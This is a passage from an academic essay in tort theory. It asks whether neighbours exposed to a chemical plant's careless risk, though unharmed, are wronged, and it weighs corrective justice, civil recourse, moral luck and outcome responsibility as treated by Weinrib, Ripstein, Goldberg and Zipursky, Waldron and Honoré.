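The American tort theorist Gregory Keating agrees with Simons that repair comes second. In 2012 Keating argued that theories like Coleman's wrongly put repair first, because tort law is a law of wrongs and not just of redress for them. Like Gardner, he regards repairing an injury as the next best thing to not causing it, so he considers corrective justice "essential but subordinate".

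Keating (2025), in *Reasonableness and Risk*, restates the position in reply to critics of his 2022 book of the same name. He argues that tort law spells out what people owe each other as they go about their lives, and that many of these duties apply before any accident. A traffic code, for instance, turns a general duty of care into rules about speed and right of way. He also stresses how little repair can achieve. A builder can make a damaged dock as good as new. If blasting kills someone, however, money can support the dependants but cannot undo the death. This limit is a good reason not to treat repair as the main purpose of tort law.

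This is not yet a reason to let the neighbours sue. Keating describes the primary duties mostly as duties to avoid *harm*, which he thinks is especially important because it damages people's ability to lead their lives. He does call luck in outcomes an "insecure ground of responsibility". But he favours spreading the cost of injuries across the businesses whose activities cause them, and that money goes to people who have been hurt. Papayannis, one of the critics he answers, also believes that our duties to each other begin before any harm occurs, and he too describes the first of them as a duty not to harm. Someone who puts primary duties first can therefore still think that the plant kept them if its neighbours were lucky enough to escape harm.

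Coleman can accept most of this. A theory of when people must repair losses need not also explain how carefully they must drive or maintain their valves. Sheinman (2003), in *Tort Law and Corrective Justice*, objects that the primary duties of tort law have nothing fundamentally to do with corrective justice, and considers this decisive against theories that explain tort law by it. Coleman could agree about the duties and claim only to explain what happens after someone breaches them. He could add that his account matches what courts do, which is normally to compensate people for injuries but not for near misses. Simons admits that on his own view this feature of tort law is contingent.

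If Coleman's principle covers only the repair of losses, however, it cannot settle whether the plant breached a duty to its neighbours when the valve failed, or whether the law should respond to such a breach in some way other than compensation. A defender of the harm requirement who wants to rule out every claim by the neighbours must therefore argue that the plant did them no wrong, as Weinrib does by treating the wrong and the injury as a single injustice.

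## Weinrib and Ripstein: one wrong, done and suffered

Ernest Weinrib, who teaches law at the University of Toronto, thinks that a plant that puts its neighbours at risk but harms none of them has done them no injustice that a court could correct. If he is right, the neighbours cannot claim even nominal damages, a possibility Coleman's argument left open. His Toronto colleague Arthur Ripstein, a philosopher, reaches the same conclusion by a different argument. Both draw on Immanuel Kant's philosophy of law, in which people may do as they like so long as their actions are compatible with everyone else's freedom.

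### One reason for both sides

In *Correlativity, Personality, and the Emerging Consensus on Corrective Justice*, Weinrib (2001) argues that a court makes a single decision when it orders a driver to pay a pedestrian $10,000. It does not decide separately that the driver should lose the money and that the pedestrian should get it, because the injustice the pedestrian complains of having suffered is the same one the driver committed. Weinrib calls this correlativity and draws from it a test for any proposed justification of liability: the reason the plaintiff wins must also be the reason the defendant loses.

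The test rules out reasons that apply to only one of the parties. That the plant is rich and well insured may be a reason to take money from it, but not to give the money to a particular neighbour. Her medical bills are a reason to give her money, but not to take it from the plant. Weinrib (1994), in *The Gains and Losses of Corrective Justice*, adds that combining a reason of each kind doesn't help. The need to deter carelessness might justify fining the plant, and the need to compensate the injured might justify paying the neighbour, but the state could do both separately. Neither reason explains why the plant should pay the neighbour directly.

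A right with a matching duty passes the test. If the neighbour's right is the reason the plant has its duty, then the plant's breach and the violation of her right are the same event. The duty must be owed to the same person whose right is violated. In Weinrib's leading example, Palsgraf, the guards may have breached a duty to the man with the package, but they did not owe that duty to Palsgraf, who was hurt.

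Correlativity is only a structure, however, and Weinrib accepts that it reveals little about which rights people have. A right not to be endangered would match a duty not to endanger, just as a right not to be injured matches a duty not to injure. To supply the content, he adds a second idea, personality, meaning a person's capacity to pursue purposes, whatever they are. Private law protects that capacity by giving people rights in their bodies, property and contracts. It doesn't require anyone to rescue a drowning stranger, because that would force a particular purpose on the rescuer.

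So the harm requirement doesn't follow from correlativity alone. Weinrib also has to show either that an injury is necessary to link the parties or that the right to one's body doesn't cover exposure to risk, and he argues for both.

### Finding the sufferer

The American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson asked why it matters morally whether a careless person actually caused the harm. She answered that causation identifies the injurer, since A hurt B, and C, D and E did not. Weinrib (1987), in *Causation and Wrongdoing*, replied that it identifies the victim instead. Coleman (1987), in *Property, Wrongfulness and the Duty to Compensate*, quotes the central passage. Weinrib argues that careless conduct is just as bad whether or not it causes harm, so causation would be irrelevant if courts judged only the defendant's conduct. But a court also orders the defendant to pay someone a sum that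 represents the harm suffered, which he thinks makes sense only if tort law is also concerned with the danger "coming to rest on a particular plaintiff".

Coleman reconstructs the whole argument roughly like this:

1. A victim is, by definition, someone who suffers harm.
2. So if a careless person must pay anyone, it must be the person he harmed.
3. People must pay only when they have been careless. (Weinrib derives this from the equal standing of property owners.)
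4. Only victims can receive compensation.
5. So careless people must compensate all their victims and nobody else.

Coleman attacks the third step because he thinks equal standing is compatible with every scheme of liability, including strict liability and no liability at all. The fourth step matters more for unrealised risk. It is true of compensation, but Weinrib began with a payment that represents harm suffered, so he can hardly conclude that courts should never order any other kind of payment. If a court awarded each neighbour $5,000 for the risk, or a token dollar, the money would not represent an illness, and anyone the gas had endangered would be the right person to receive it.

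In *The Idea of Private Law* (1995), Weinrib goes beyond compensation and writes that without an injury "there is no sufferer to whom the actor is liable". Adar and Perry, who quote the passage, explain that the injury is supposed to distinguish the plaintiff from others who faced similar risks. Weinrib concedes that luck decides who gets hurt and that this can look morally arbitrary, but he thinks correlativity depends on it.

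Adar and Perry object that the duty of care already links the parties. The plant's managers owed a duty to the 100 people on the street but not to somebody in Lima. Weinrib himself asks how the law can pick one plaintiff and one defendant out of everybody alive. The duty seems to provide the answer before anyone falls ill, which is why Adar and Perry call the injury superfluous for this purpose.

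Adar and Perry are right that a court does not need an injury to identify a plaintiff. A defender of Weinrib might object that the duty links the plant to 100 people, while corrective justice only ever links two. But if the gas had made all 100 neighbours ill, the plant would face 100 claims, each between itself and one neighbour, and nobody would say that there were too many sufferers for corrective justice. Each endangered neighbour forms a pair with the plant in the same way.

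Weinrib's better argument is that the injury completes the wrong. His 2001 article describes the elements of negligence as stages in a single sequence that runs from the defendant's act to the plaintiff's injury, so the sequence is incomplete if no one is injured. A risk is unreasonable because of how likely and how grave its effects on other people would be. The duty extends to the people the risk might foreseeably affect, and causation requires that this same risk turned into an injury.

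He has continued to treat causation as central. In *Causal Uncertainty*, Weinrib (2016) considers cases where nobody can tell which of several defendants caused an injury, or whether it came from the innocent or the wrongful part of a defendant's conduct. He thinks corrective justice can resolve these cases, but they all involve an injured plaintiff, so they do not help the neighbours.

It doesn't follow from the sequence that the wrong happens at its end. A burglar completes his plan only when he has the silver, but he wrongs the householder earlier, when he climbs through the window. To show that negligence is different, Weinrib has to say what the plaintiff's right is.

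### Having less than one's right

Weinrib distinguishes two kinds of loss. A factual loss (he calls it "material" in the 1994 essay) leaves you with less than you had before. A normative loss leaves you with less than you ought to have under the norm that governs your dealings with the other person. His own examples cover the first three rows of this table:

| What happens | Factual loss | Normative loss |
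|---|---|---|
| A careless driver breaks your leg | Yes | Yes |
| A driver breaks your leg without being at fault | Yes | No |
| A stranger crosses your field and damages nothing | No | Yes |
| A careless driver just misses you | No | Disputed |

The distinction is meant to solve a problem in Aristotle's account, that gains and losses seldom match. Weinrib argues that normative gain and loss always match because they are two descriptions of one wrong. If a neighbour dies, the plant has "gained" by breaching its duty, and the victim has lost because their right was violated. The $5 million in damages measures that wrong in money for both of them.

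He thinks Aristotle must have had something like this in mind. Aristotle's judge restores the parties to equality. If that meant equality of wealth, the victim of a tort could sue only someone who had been exactly as rich as the victim.

Simons (1996), in *Justification in Private Law*, a review of Weinrib's book, finds "normative loss" ambiguous. It might simply mean the violation of a right. Gain and loss would then match, since every violated right corresponds to a breached duty. But a violated right would then be enough for a normative loss, as when the stranger crosses your field, and Weinrib would need a separate reason to require factual injury in negligence. Alternatively, the term might mean a violated right together with a factual loss. In that case the matching gain should be factual too, and Weinrib agrees that careless people often gain nothing. Simons says he remains mystified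 about what a careless driver is supposed to have too much of.

Weinrib does offer a separate reason, which Simons quotes. He allows that exposure to risk might count as a factual loss if we think of the body as a capital asset that has lost some of its value, but he denies that it is a normative loss. In his view, people have an immediate right in their bodies because the body is what they act with. The prospect of injury can at most affect the body later, so security from that prospect is not "a present right".

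Simons thinks this begs the question, and it is hard to disagree. People can have rights today that concern the future. Weinrib himself counts the right to performance of a contract among the basic rights of private law, and a buyer whose coal is due in March has that right in January. Unlike the neighbours, the buyer made an agreement that created the right. That difference may matter, but it has nothing to do with whether the injury is present or future.

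Weinrib's account of what is unfair about carelessness makes his position harder to defend. American courts often require a precaution only if it costs less than the expected loss it would prevent, a test named after Judge Learned Hand. The plant easily fails this test because it saved $20,000 on maintenance and created an expected loss of $500,000. Weinrib still rejects the test, because it lets defendants keep a surplus at the expense of the people they endanger. He says that refusing to reduce a serious risk treats the world as a "dumping ground" for one's harmful effects. Simons objects that this would make even careful drivers negligent, since driving always carries some risk. Weinrib's objection to the surplus also applies to the plants on the lucky streets, which kept their $20,000 too.

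In his 1987 article, Weinrib wrote that "in acting negligently the defendant treats and the plaintiff is treated unequally", a remark that Adar and Perry quote. If acting carelessly itself treats the neighbours unequally, the plant treated them unequally when it skipped the maintenance, whether or not anyone later fell ill.

### Ripstein on what people already have

Ripstein better explains why the stranger in the field wrongs the owner but the plant does not wrong its neighbours. He sets out his explanation in *Civil Recourse and Separation of Wrongs and Remedies* (2011), a reply to Goldberg and Zipursky that he wrote while working on his book *Private Wrongs* (2016).

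In his view, private law protects people's means: their bodies, abilities and property (and reputation, though he sets it aside). You use your means to pursue whatever purposes you choose. They are yours in the sense that you, and no other private person, get to decide what they are used for. This holds whether or not your purposes are worthwhile, and however much or little your means benefit you.

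The law protects only what you already have. Someone who refuses to help you, however badly you need it, does not wrong you, because you still have the means you had before. For the same reason, the island shopkeepers have no claim for the damage to the bridge, which they depended on but did not own. Ripstein accepts this even if the culprit damaged the bridge out of malice, because in his view a bad motive cannot turn an otherwise permissible act into a wrong.

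Other people can interfere with your means by using them without your permission, which is trespass, or by damaging them through the side effects of using their own, as in negligence. A stranger who crosses your field uses it for a purpose you did not set, so the wrong is complete even if the grass recovers and he honestly thought the field was his. The law can forbid all trespass because everyone can use their own things without using anyone else's. It cannot forbid every side effect, because then hardly anyone could do anything, so liability in negligence depends on whether the defendant's conduct was too dangerous.

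On a lucky street, the plant has interfered in neither way. It has damaged nobody's body or property. The gas did touch the neighbours, but Ripstein thinks a person can use something only intentionally, and the managers did not intend to use anyone's lungs. The neighbours could still use their bodies as they saw fit. Ripstein writes that "You do not have a right that your means be secure," only a right that other people not damage them by acting in ways that characteristically cause damage.

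This answers Simons's objection. In Ripstein's view, there has been no violation until the damage occurs, so he is not requiring a factual loss in addition to a violated right. Crossing a field differs from leaking gas because the law prohibits using what belongs to others, but does not prohibit merely putting it at risk.

Ripstein also compares the word "wrong" to the word "uncle". A ball would have a certain mass even if nothing else existed, but a man is an uncle only in relation to a niece or nephew, and he can't be one to a greater or lesser degree. This explains well why a wrong needs two people, but it doesn't show that a wrong needs an injury, because endangering someone also takes two people. The plant could not have endangered anyone if the street had been empty.

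Ripstein's earlier work seems more favourable to the neighbours. In *Equality, Responsibility, and the Law* (1999), he described tort law through the idea of fair terms of interaction. He wrote, in a passage Adar and Perry quote, that a concern for "equal liberty and security for all" sets the boundaries between people. Adar and Perry think such ideas implicitly support claims without injury, though they concede that neither Ripstein nor the other theorists they discuss drew that conclusion. It would have been a natural conclusion, because by skipping the maintenance the plant took more liberty than fair terms allow and left its neighbours with less security, and it had done both by the time the valve failed.

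The 2011 article blocks this argument by denying that people have a right to security. It also brings Ripstein closer to Weinrib, who said in 2001 that Ripstein had always accepted correlativity but rejected personality. Ten years later, Ripstein described the people private law protects much as Weinrib had, as beings who set their own purposes, whatever those are.

### Whether the reply assumes its conclusion

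The best defence of the harm requirement to come out of this work starts from the premise that the neighbours have a right that the plant not injure them through carelessness. The plant did not injure them, so it violated no right of theirs, and a court has nothing to correct, even with a token dollar. The Supreme Court of Canada reasoned in much the same way in Babstock. If the first premise is true, the defence also answers Adar and Perry, because a duty of care can link the plant to each neighbour without the plant having breached it in the full sense.

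But the first premise is very close to the conclusion. Anyone who thinks the neighbours also have a right not to be endangered will reject the second step, because the plant could then have violated a right without injuring anybody. Correlativity cannot settle the disagreement, since each right has a matching duty.

Some of what Weinrib writes favours the wider right. In the 2001 article, he refers to "the duty not to create the risk". In the 1994 essay, he says that right and duty are connected because "the content of the right is the object of the duty". If both statements are accurate, each neighbour has a right that the plant not create the risk. The first may just be loosely worded. He also says that a duty must cover the kind of violation the plaintiff suffered, and he may have had only injuries in mind. Ripstein avoids the difficulty by describing the duty from the start as a duty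 not to damage.

Ripstein also gives an independent argument for the narrower right, which is that people exposed to a risk can still use everything they have. But so can an owner who was away when the stranger crossed the field. In Ripstein's view, the stranger wronged the owner by taking over a decision that belonged to the owner. The neighbours could say something similar, since the managers decided for them that each would bear a 1-in-1,000 chance of death so that the plant could save money.

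Ripstein could answer that the managers only decided what to do with their own valve, and that every driver makes a similar decision about pedestrians. That is true of careful drivers, who stay within limits that everyone has to accept if anyone is to drive. The plant exceeded those limits, which Ripstein himself uses to distinguish wrongful injuries from bad luck. He can still say that exceeding them is not enough for a wrong. But the need to leave people free to act doesn't support that claim, because a duty not to impose excessive risks would leave a careful plant free to do everything it may do now.

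Adar and Perry put the neighbours' complaint in terms of respect. Careless people allow themselves more freedom than others have and leave those others less safe, even if they mean no harm and never notice the danger. Ripstein's point about bad motives therefore doesn't answer Adar and Perry, because the complaint is about how the plant treated its neighbours, not what the managers were thinking.

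Ripstein can still explain a lot of law with a single idea, including why there is no general duty to rescue, why the shopkeepers cannot sue over the bridge, and why a harmless trespass is a wrong while a near miss is not. This is some evidence that the harm requirement belongs to a coherent system, but it is weaker evidence that the requirement is just, particularly for someone who already doubts that a passer-by should be free to let a child drown.

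Weinrib's method has the same limit. He starts with private law as it stands and looks for the most general ideas implicit in its rules. He thinks those ideas can be used to criticise rules that don't fit them, but a right not to be endangered would fit correlativity. According to Simons, Weinrib also grants that society might be better off replacing tort law with a no-fault scheme, since his theory does not address whether legal rules are desirable. The law he starts from already contains the harm requirement, so it is not surprising that he finds a right not to be injured implicit in it. If a legislature abolished the requirement, applying his method to the new law would presumably yield a right not to be endangered.

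## Civil recourse: the right to act against a wrongdoer

If the leaking gas makes one of the neighbours ill, it is up to her to seek damages from the plant. She can sue, settle, forgive the managers or let the deadline for suing pass. John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky, two American law professors, think this freedom to choose shows what tort law is for. In their view, tort law gives the victim of a legal wrong a power, which they call civil recourse, to act against the wrongdoer through the courts.

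Goldberg and Zipursky agree with Weinrib and Ripstein that a tort is a wrong to a particular person, not just an occasion for deciding who should bear a loss. On their account in *Torts as Wrongs* (2010), courts spell out which ways of treating people are legal wrongs and give the victims a way to respond.

### A power to sue and a duty to repair

A legal power is an ability to change someone's legal position by choosing to. For instance, someone who accepts an offer to buy a car creates new legal duties. A tort victim has a similar power because she can sue and, if she proves her case, get a court to order the wrongdoer to pay.

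Suppose the plant knows that it made her ill and keeps quiet, hoping she never finds out. On the textbook view, and on Coleman's, the plant already has a duty to repair the injury and is failing to perform it. According to Goldberg and Zipursky, she can sue the plant, but it has no legal duty to pay her until a court orders it to. Its silence may still be shabby. In a 2003 sentence that Ripstein quotes, Zipursky wrote that a right to sue is "a privilege and a power", and that the state takes no position on whether using it would be good.

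Zipursky argued in 1998 that if the state forbids victims to retaliate, fairness requires it to give them this power as a civilised alternative. The idea that governments owe their citizens redress is much older. Goldberg (1999), in *Rights and wrongs*, finds it in the eighteenth-century English jurist William Blackstone, who thought government was "officially bound" to define private wrongs and provide redress for them.

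Goldberg and Zipursky treat full compensation as the default remedy, but they do not think redress always requires it. This looks promising for the neighbours on the lucky streets. Under Coleman's theory they were owed nothing because they had no loss to repair, but a person can respond to a wrong that caused her no loss, as the owner of the field does when he sues the stranger who walked across it.

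### The argument of "Unrealized Torts"

Goldberg and Zipursky had nevertheless rejected most claims like the neighbours' in their 2002 paper "Unrealized Torts". The paper is about people who have not fallen ill after someone carelessly exposed them to a danger, such as a toxic substance.

The argument starts from the premise that there are no inchoate torts, so nobody has a power to sue until a wrong is complete. Goldberg and Zipursky hold that the duty in negligence is to take care not to cause an injury, rather than to avoid creating risks. Breaching the whole duty therefore requires both carelessness and an injury. A plant that carelessly exposes its neighbours to gas without injuring them has not completed the wrong. Calling the heightened risk a "harm" doesn't help the neighbours, because the plant had no duty to spare them that kind of harm.

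The argument depends mostly on the claim about the duty. Adar and Perry reply that negligence law has never required people to avoid causing harm as such, since a driver who takes every reasonable precaution and still hits a child has breached no duty. The law requires only that people keep the risks they impose at a reasonable level. They conclude that this is the duty, and that a person breaches it as soon as they exceed that level.

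That conclusion does not follow. Suppose you promise to arrive by noon and the drive normally takes an hour, so you ought to leave by eleven. If you leave at half past and arrive on time because every light is green, you have been careless about your promise but you have kept it. Similarly, someone who is careless but injures no one could still have complied with a duty not to injure people carelessly. As Hurd and Moore pointed out, that duty would call for the same precautions as a duty about risk. But this only shows that the law could contain the duty that Goldberg and Zipursky describe. They also need a reason why it should, and the best known of the several they offer is about freedom.

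### A zone of free action

Most people are careless fairly often. They glance at a phone while driving or leave a rake across a path, and they aren't sued because nobody gets hurt. Goldberg and Zipursky call this a "buffer zone for free action". If every careless act could lead to a lawsuit, they write, tort law "would likely be seen and felt as burdensome, if not intolerable".

In the example of the 1,000 plants, there would be 100,000 residents with a claim instead of about 100 deaths to sue over.

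Adar and Perry take the worry about freedom seriously but think the law already addresses it. The standard of care forbids only unreasonable risks, and courts weigh people's freedom to act against other people's safety when deciding which risks are unreasonable. Giving careless people extra freedom would upset that balance in their favour. Adar and Perry would accept particular exceptions for practical reasons, but not a general immunity for anyone whose carelessness harms nobody.

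Goldberg and Zipursky's own theory strengthens this reply. In a passage from *Torts as Wrongs* that Ripstein quotes, they say that tort duties protect only interests important enough to justify restricting other people's liberty. So the law considers liberty when it decides whether to impose a duty and again when it decides how much care the duty requires, and the buffer zone would count it a third time.

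The reply is less convincing about people who were careful all along. Courts make mistakes, and it is easier to accuse a careful driver of a near miss than of breaking someone's leg. Requiring an injury keeps most such accusations out of court. That is a good reason to have some filter, but courts could use a different one, such as refusing to hear claims about small or momentary risks. Adar and Perry already limit their moral argument to substantial risks. The plant's neighbours would pass that kind of filter more easily than someone who once stepped over a rake. Everyone needs some room for lapses of attention, but a company that skips maintenance to save $20,000 has made a deliberate choice.

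Goldberg and Zipursky allow some claims before any physical injury. They accept that a person who fears a future injury may deserve damages if the fear comes from exposure to an objective threat, and they compare such claims to assault. They also think a court may order a defendant to fund medical monitoring while the danger lasts. Adar and Perry regard these concessions as a retreat. The concessions are more limited than that suggests, because a wrong modelled on assault is complete once the victim is afraid, and an order to fund monitoring does not compensate anyone for a completed tort. But allowing monitoring orders shows that a person can have some power to go to court before the wrong is complete. Neither concession helps the neighbours on a lucky street, who were never afraid, had no tests and are no longer in danger.

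### Ripstein's reply

Goldberg and Zipursky present civil recourse as a rival to corrective justice. Ripstein argued in 2011 that civil recourse is how courts carry out corrective justice. He finds four objections to corrective justice in their work and answers each.

One objection is that corrective justice cannot explain why the victim gets to choose whether to sue. If justice requires the wrongdoer to repair the injury, the state should presumably see to it, whatever the victim wants. Some criminal fraud statutes work like this, requiring the fraudster to repay people who never asked for the money. Ripstein answers that anyone who has a private right may decide whether to insist on it. If a landowner puts up with a neighbour's noise, it doesn't follow that the neighbour had no duty to keep quiet. Similarly, the state won't collect an unpaid bill unless the creditor asks, but the customer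 still owes the money.

This seems right as far as it goes, and the two sides are closer here than their labels suggest. Ripstein says that corrective justice is a principle for courts, and that it imposes no duty of repair until the victim demands repair and a court agrees. But he insists that the victim's original right survives the wrong. If you take my raincoat by mistake, you must give it back because it is still mine, and if you carelessly destroy it, you must replace it for the same reason. In his view, a victim who sues is enforcing a right she had all along.

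Goldberg and Zipursky also object that tort law protects a hodgepodge of interests, which looks more like a selection judges have made over time than the working out of one principle. Goldberg thinks annoyance, for example, is too slight an interest for negligence law to protect. Ripstein replies that protection depends on whether anyone's right is at stake, not on the weight of the interest, and that nobody has a right to be free from annoyance. He adds that many social norms require people to help each other, and that if judges simply adopted the weightiest norms, it would be hard to explain why they leave out the duty to rescue.

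The objection about remedies is that courts order many things besides compensation, and that even compensation can look unjust. For example, someone with an unusually fragile skull can recover the full cost of a terrible injury from a driver who was only slightly careless. Goldberg and Zipursky doubt that this is justice between the two. Ripstein thinks it is, because the driver deprived the victim of something that was hers, and the remedy depends on what she lost rather than how badly the driver behaved. He then asks why courts would measure damages by the injury at all if the purpose of a lawsuit were to satisfy a grievance.

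He is less persuasive about remedies that don't compensate for any loss. He allows that a court that reasons punitively may be misapplying the principles of private law. He may be right, but a theory that can dismiss conflicting decisions as mistakes is hard to test against what courts do.

The last objection is Zipursky's argument that "reasonable" in negligence law refers to what ordinarily competent people do and need not concern risk. A waiter who drops a plate may have been careless without taking an unreasonable risk. Ripstein answers that carrying soup clumsily is a fault because the soup might spill on someone. On his view, the conduct of ordinary careful people helps show how much danger is too much, but the standard still concerns danger to others. If he is right, the waiter is at fault towards the customers before any soup spills, which is in slight tension with Ripstein's view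 that the waiter wrongs nobody unless the soup lands on someone.

A dilemma about revenge underlies these replies. The state may offer lawsuits in place of revenge because victims have rights that a court can judge more fairly than they can. In that case, Ripstein says, civil recourse is just corrective justice administered by courts. Alternatively, the state may offer lawsuits to placate angry people. But people are also angry at a man who calmly watches a stranger drown, and tort law ordinarily gives nobody a claim against him. Goldberg and Zipursky can hardly accept this second account, since they insist that a plaintiff prove a legal wrong and not just a grievance.

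### If the law called endangerment a wrong

The two theories differ more clearly on whether the law could change. Ripstein thinks courts give concrete form to a structure of rights that does not depend on their decisions, and in which merely endangering someone is not a wrong. If a legislature let the neighbours sue for the risk, he would presumably say that it had created something other than a private wrong.

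Goldberg and Zipursky leave more to lawmakers. According to a review of their *Recognizing Wrongs* (2020), a tort must be a type of conduct that an authoritative legal source has recognised as a wrong. A statute is such a source. Goldberg argued in 2005 that Americans have a constitutional right to a body of law for redressing private wrongs, but not to any specific version of its rules, and that legislatures have a duty to improve tort law. On this view, a legislature could in principle create a new wrong of careless endangerment, and the neighbours would then have the same kind of power as any other victim.

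One obstacle is that the book also requires every tort to include an injury. "Injury" here cannot mean loss, since a stranger who crosses a field and leaves no trace still commits the tort of trespass. If that stranger injures the landowner, a legislature could perhaps say that a plant injures its neighbours by exposing them to a 1-in-1,000 chance of death. Goldberg and Zipursky could answer that the stranger interferes with something the owner has now, while the plant only creates a risk of interference. But that is Ripstein's argument, and it depends on his account of what people have rights to.

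Adar and Perry cite civil recourse theory to support the claim that the state owes redress to anyone who suffers a wrong. Goldberg and Zipursky can accept that claim and still deny that the law now treats endangerment as a wrong. Civil recourse theory therefore supports redress for the neighbours only if the plant wronged them, and it gives no independent reason to think the plant did.

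## Luck in outcomes and responsibility for harm

Like the neighbours on the lucky streets, the operators of the plants that killed someone have a complaint about the harm requirement. They were no more careless than the operators of the 905 or so plants that killed nobody, yet only they face claims for millions of dollars.

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron (1995), in *Moments of Carelessness and Massive Loss*, illustrates the problem with two drivers called Fate and Fortune. Each is driving through a shopping district at about the speed limit when he turns his head for a moment to look at a sale sign in a shoe shop. The traffic ahead of Fortune is moving smoothly, and he finishes his journey without incident. The traffic ahead of Fate has slowed down, and he hits a motorcyclist called Hurt, who will spend the rest of his life in a wheelchair. Hurt sues for $5 million, enough to bankrupt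 Fate, while Fortune owes nothing.

Nearly everyone who drives has, like Fortune, been careless without hurting anyone. *Strict Liability and the Mitigation of Moral Luck* (Keating, 2006) retells Waldron's story of Fate and Fortune and cites a 1970 US Department of Transportation study, which found that a "good" driver in Washington, D.C., defined as one with no accident in the past five years, made at least nine errors in an average five minutes of driving. In practice Fate's insurer would probably pay Hurt, but Waldron asks whether the liability that the insurance covers is fair.

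### Moral luck

In 1976, the philosophers Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel each published a paper on what they called moral luck. A person is subject to moral luck when our judgment of him depends on something he did not control. Nagel imagines a truck driver who hasn't had his brakes checked and kills a child who runs into the road. The driver will blame himself for the death. If no child had run out, he would have blamed himself only slightly, for the brakes, although his neglect would have been the same.

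In Williams's version the driver is not at fault at all, yet he feels a kind of regret that a bystander does not. Williams called this agent-regret, which people feel about an event because they caused it. The driver's friends will rightly tell him that he couldn't have helped it, but we would think less of him if he agreed too readily.

Agent-regret suggests that people have a special connection to what they cause, but it is weak evidence that they owe anything. Williams's driver feels it even though he is not liable in negligence. Someone who narrowly misses a child may also lose sleep over the near miss.

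Keating distinguishes two ways luck can matter after an accident. It can affect how much we should blame someone and whether he has to repair the harm. Blame seems more a matter for morality, and repair more for law. Keating warns against separating them too sharply, because a court that finds someone negligent is criticising that person, and the legal duty to repair rests partly on a moral one. Enoch and Marmor (2007), in *The case against moral luck*, reject moral luck but grant that reckless driving seems morally different when it kills someone. One could agree with them that Fate and Fortune are equally blameworthy and still think only Fate owes Hurt anything.

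### The argument from control

The case against the harm requirement goes roughly like this:

1. People should answer only for what they control.
2. Careless people do not control whether their carelessness injures anyone.
3. So equally careless people should bear equal liability.
4. Under the harm requirement, one of them may owe a ruinous sum while the other owes nothing.
5. So the harm requirement is unjust.

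The second premise is only partly true. Fate could not control whether the traffic slowed while he was looking away, but by watching the road he could have made sure that he would owe Hurt nothing. Gardner (2001) points out in *Obligations and Outcomes in the Law of Torts* that taking reasonable care is always enough to avoid liability in negligence, so people can plan their lives around it. Nagel thought this made negligence liability defensible. It holds people responsible for what luck contributes, but only if they contributed something themselves. Simons takes no side on moral luck, but he insists that no one is responsible without at least some fault, judged before the outcome.

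This explains why Fate owes more than a careful driver would, but not why he owes more than Fortune, who had the same control.

The first premise is too strong. If we should answer only for what we control, we should not answer for the risks we create either, because they also depend partly on luck. Handfield and Pisciotta concede this in *Is the Risk–Liability Theory Compatible with Negligence Law?*, even though they defend liability for risk. An example they use to make a different point illustrates the problem. A hang-glider pilot plans to land in a field. The risk to others is negligible if the field is empty and serious if someone is walking there, and the pilot may have no control over whether anyone is. Similarly, Fate had no control over the shop's tempting sign, and he may have been born easily distracted.

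Gardner thinks this defeats any general objection to moral luck. Something counts as luck only relative to a baseline that we don't treat as luck, and everything a person does is luck relative to some baseline. For example, a man who tries to murder a professional rival might have led a blameless life with the same genes. Nagel wrote that under this kind of scrutiny the area of genuine agency seems to shrink "to an extensionless point". Gardner takes this to show that the objection is mistaken somewhere. That reading is generous to Nagel, who thought that in a sense the problem has no solution. But Gardner seems right that the critic needs a specific reason to put the baseline between conduct and outcome.

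Such a reason is hard to find. Handfield and Pisciotta discuss *Summers v Tice* (1948), in which two hunters carelessly fired towards the plaintiff and only one of them hit him. It seems arbitrary that the one who missed should escape liability because of his luck. But they admit that this way of putting it begs the question, because it takes for granted that missing someone makes no moral difference. (The California court made both hunters liable because nobody could tell whose shot had caused the injury.)

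A weaker and more plausible premise is that luck should not make a $5 million difference to what people owe without a good reason. Defenders of the harm requirement then have to give that reason.

### Who would get the money

A fund like the one that Coleman's annulment view allowed would satisfy the argument from control. Fate and Fortune would pay the same amount for the risk created by a careless glance, and all the money could go to injured people such as Hurt, with none going to the motorcyclists whom Fortune endangered.

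Common ownership would have much the same effect. If one company owned all 1,000 chemical plants, it should expect about 100 deaths. The actual number would usually fall between 80 and 120, so its bill would usually be between $400 million and $600 million, and luck would have little effect on its liability. Keating counts this kind of effect in favour of making businesses pay for the injuries their activities cause. Yet the neighbours on the company's lucky streets would still receive nothing.

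The argument from control is therefore an objection to how careless people are treated. We could meet that objection completely without giving anyone a claim for having been endangered. To show that the neighbours have such a claim, we need a different argument, based on what happened to them.

### Honoré's bet

Tony Honoré, an Oxford legal scholar, defended the idea that people are responsible for how their actions turn out, which he called outcome responsibility. In 1988 he compared acting to betting, and in *Being Responsible and Being a Victim of Circumstance* (1998) he wrote that "to act is to some extent to take a chance". A business manager gets credit when the market happens to move the right way, as does a party leader when the opposition happens to collapse. Honoré argues that people who accept credit for their lucky successes cannot disown their unlucky failures. He calls this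 taking the rough with the smooth. Whoever controls a situation that could turn out well or badly is entitled to the benefits and must bear the risk of the losses.

Responsibility in this sense is much wider than blame. Someone who unavoidably trips a stranger still owes an apology. Adams (2014), in *No-Fault Responsibility for Outcomes*, explains that we can be responsible for bad outcomes without being at fault because it is often right to risk an outcome that it would be wrong to choose. Honoré agrees that a person who is responsible need not always pay compensation. Requiring compensation needs a further justification, such as fault or an unusually dangerous activity.

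He also argues that we would hardly be persons without outcome responsibility, because people base their sense of who they are largely on what they have done, including their mistakes. His example is the Czech dissident Václav Havel, who wrote what he thought was a cleverly phrased letter from detention asking for his release. The authorities let him go and then used the letter to discredit him. It took Havel five years to stop blaming circumstances and accept the mistake as his own.

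One worry about the bet is that some people lose far more than they win. Honoré answers that even they benefit, because the system also holds others responsible for harming them. That protection has some value to Fate, but probably less than the $5 million he loses. His one failure bankrupts him, and he gets only a little credit, mostly informal, for arriving safely on other days.

Still, the bet explains why Fate can't leave Hurt with the loss. It also gives Fortune a reason to think he owes nothing, because people who win bets keep their winnings. But Fortune was betting with other people's safety. The motorcyclists near him might have lost the use of their legs, and they had nothing to gain from his look at some cheap shoes. Honoré's principle allows people to keep the benefits of a risk they control, but it isn't clear that this should cover a risk they had no right to impose on others.

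### Perry on who should bear the loss

Coleman's critic Stephen Perry (1992), in *The Moral Foundations of Tort Law*, gives outcome responsibility a narrower basis. He thinks people are responsible for a harm they helped cause if they could have foreseen and avoided it. This makes control matter without requiring complete control. Fate, the driver, could not know when the traffic would slow, but he could foresee that looking away might injure someone, and he could have kept his eyes on the road.

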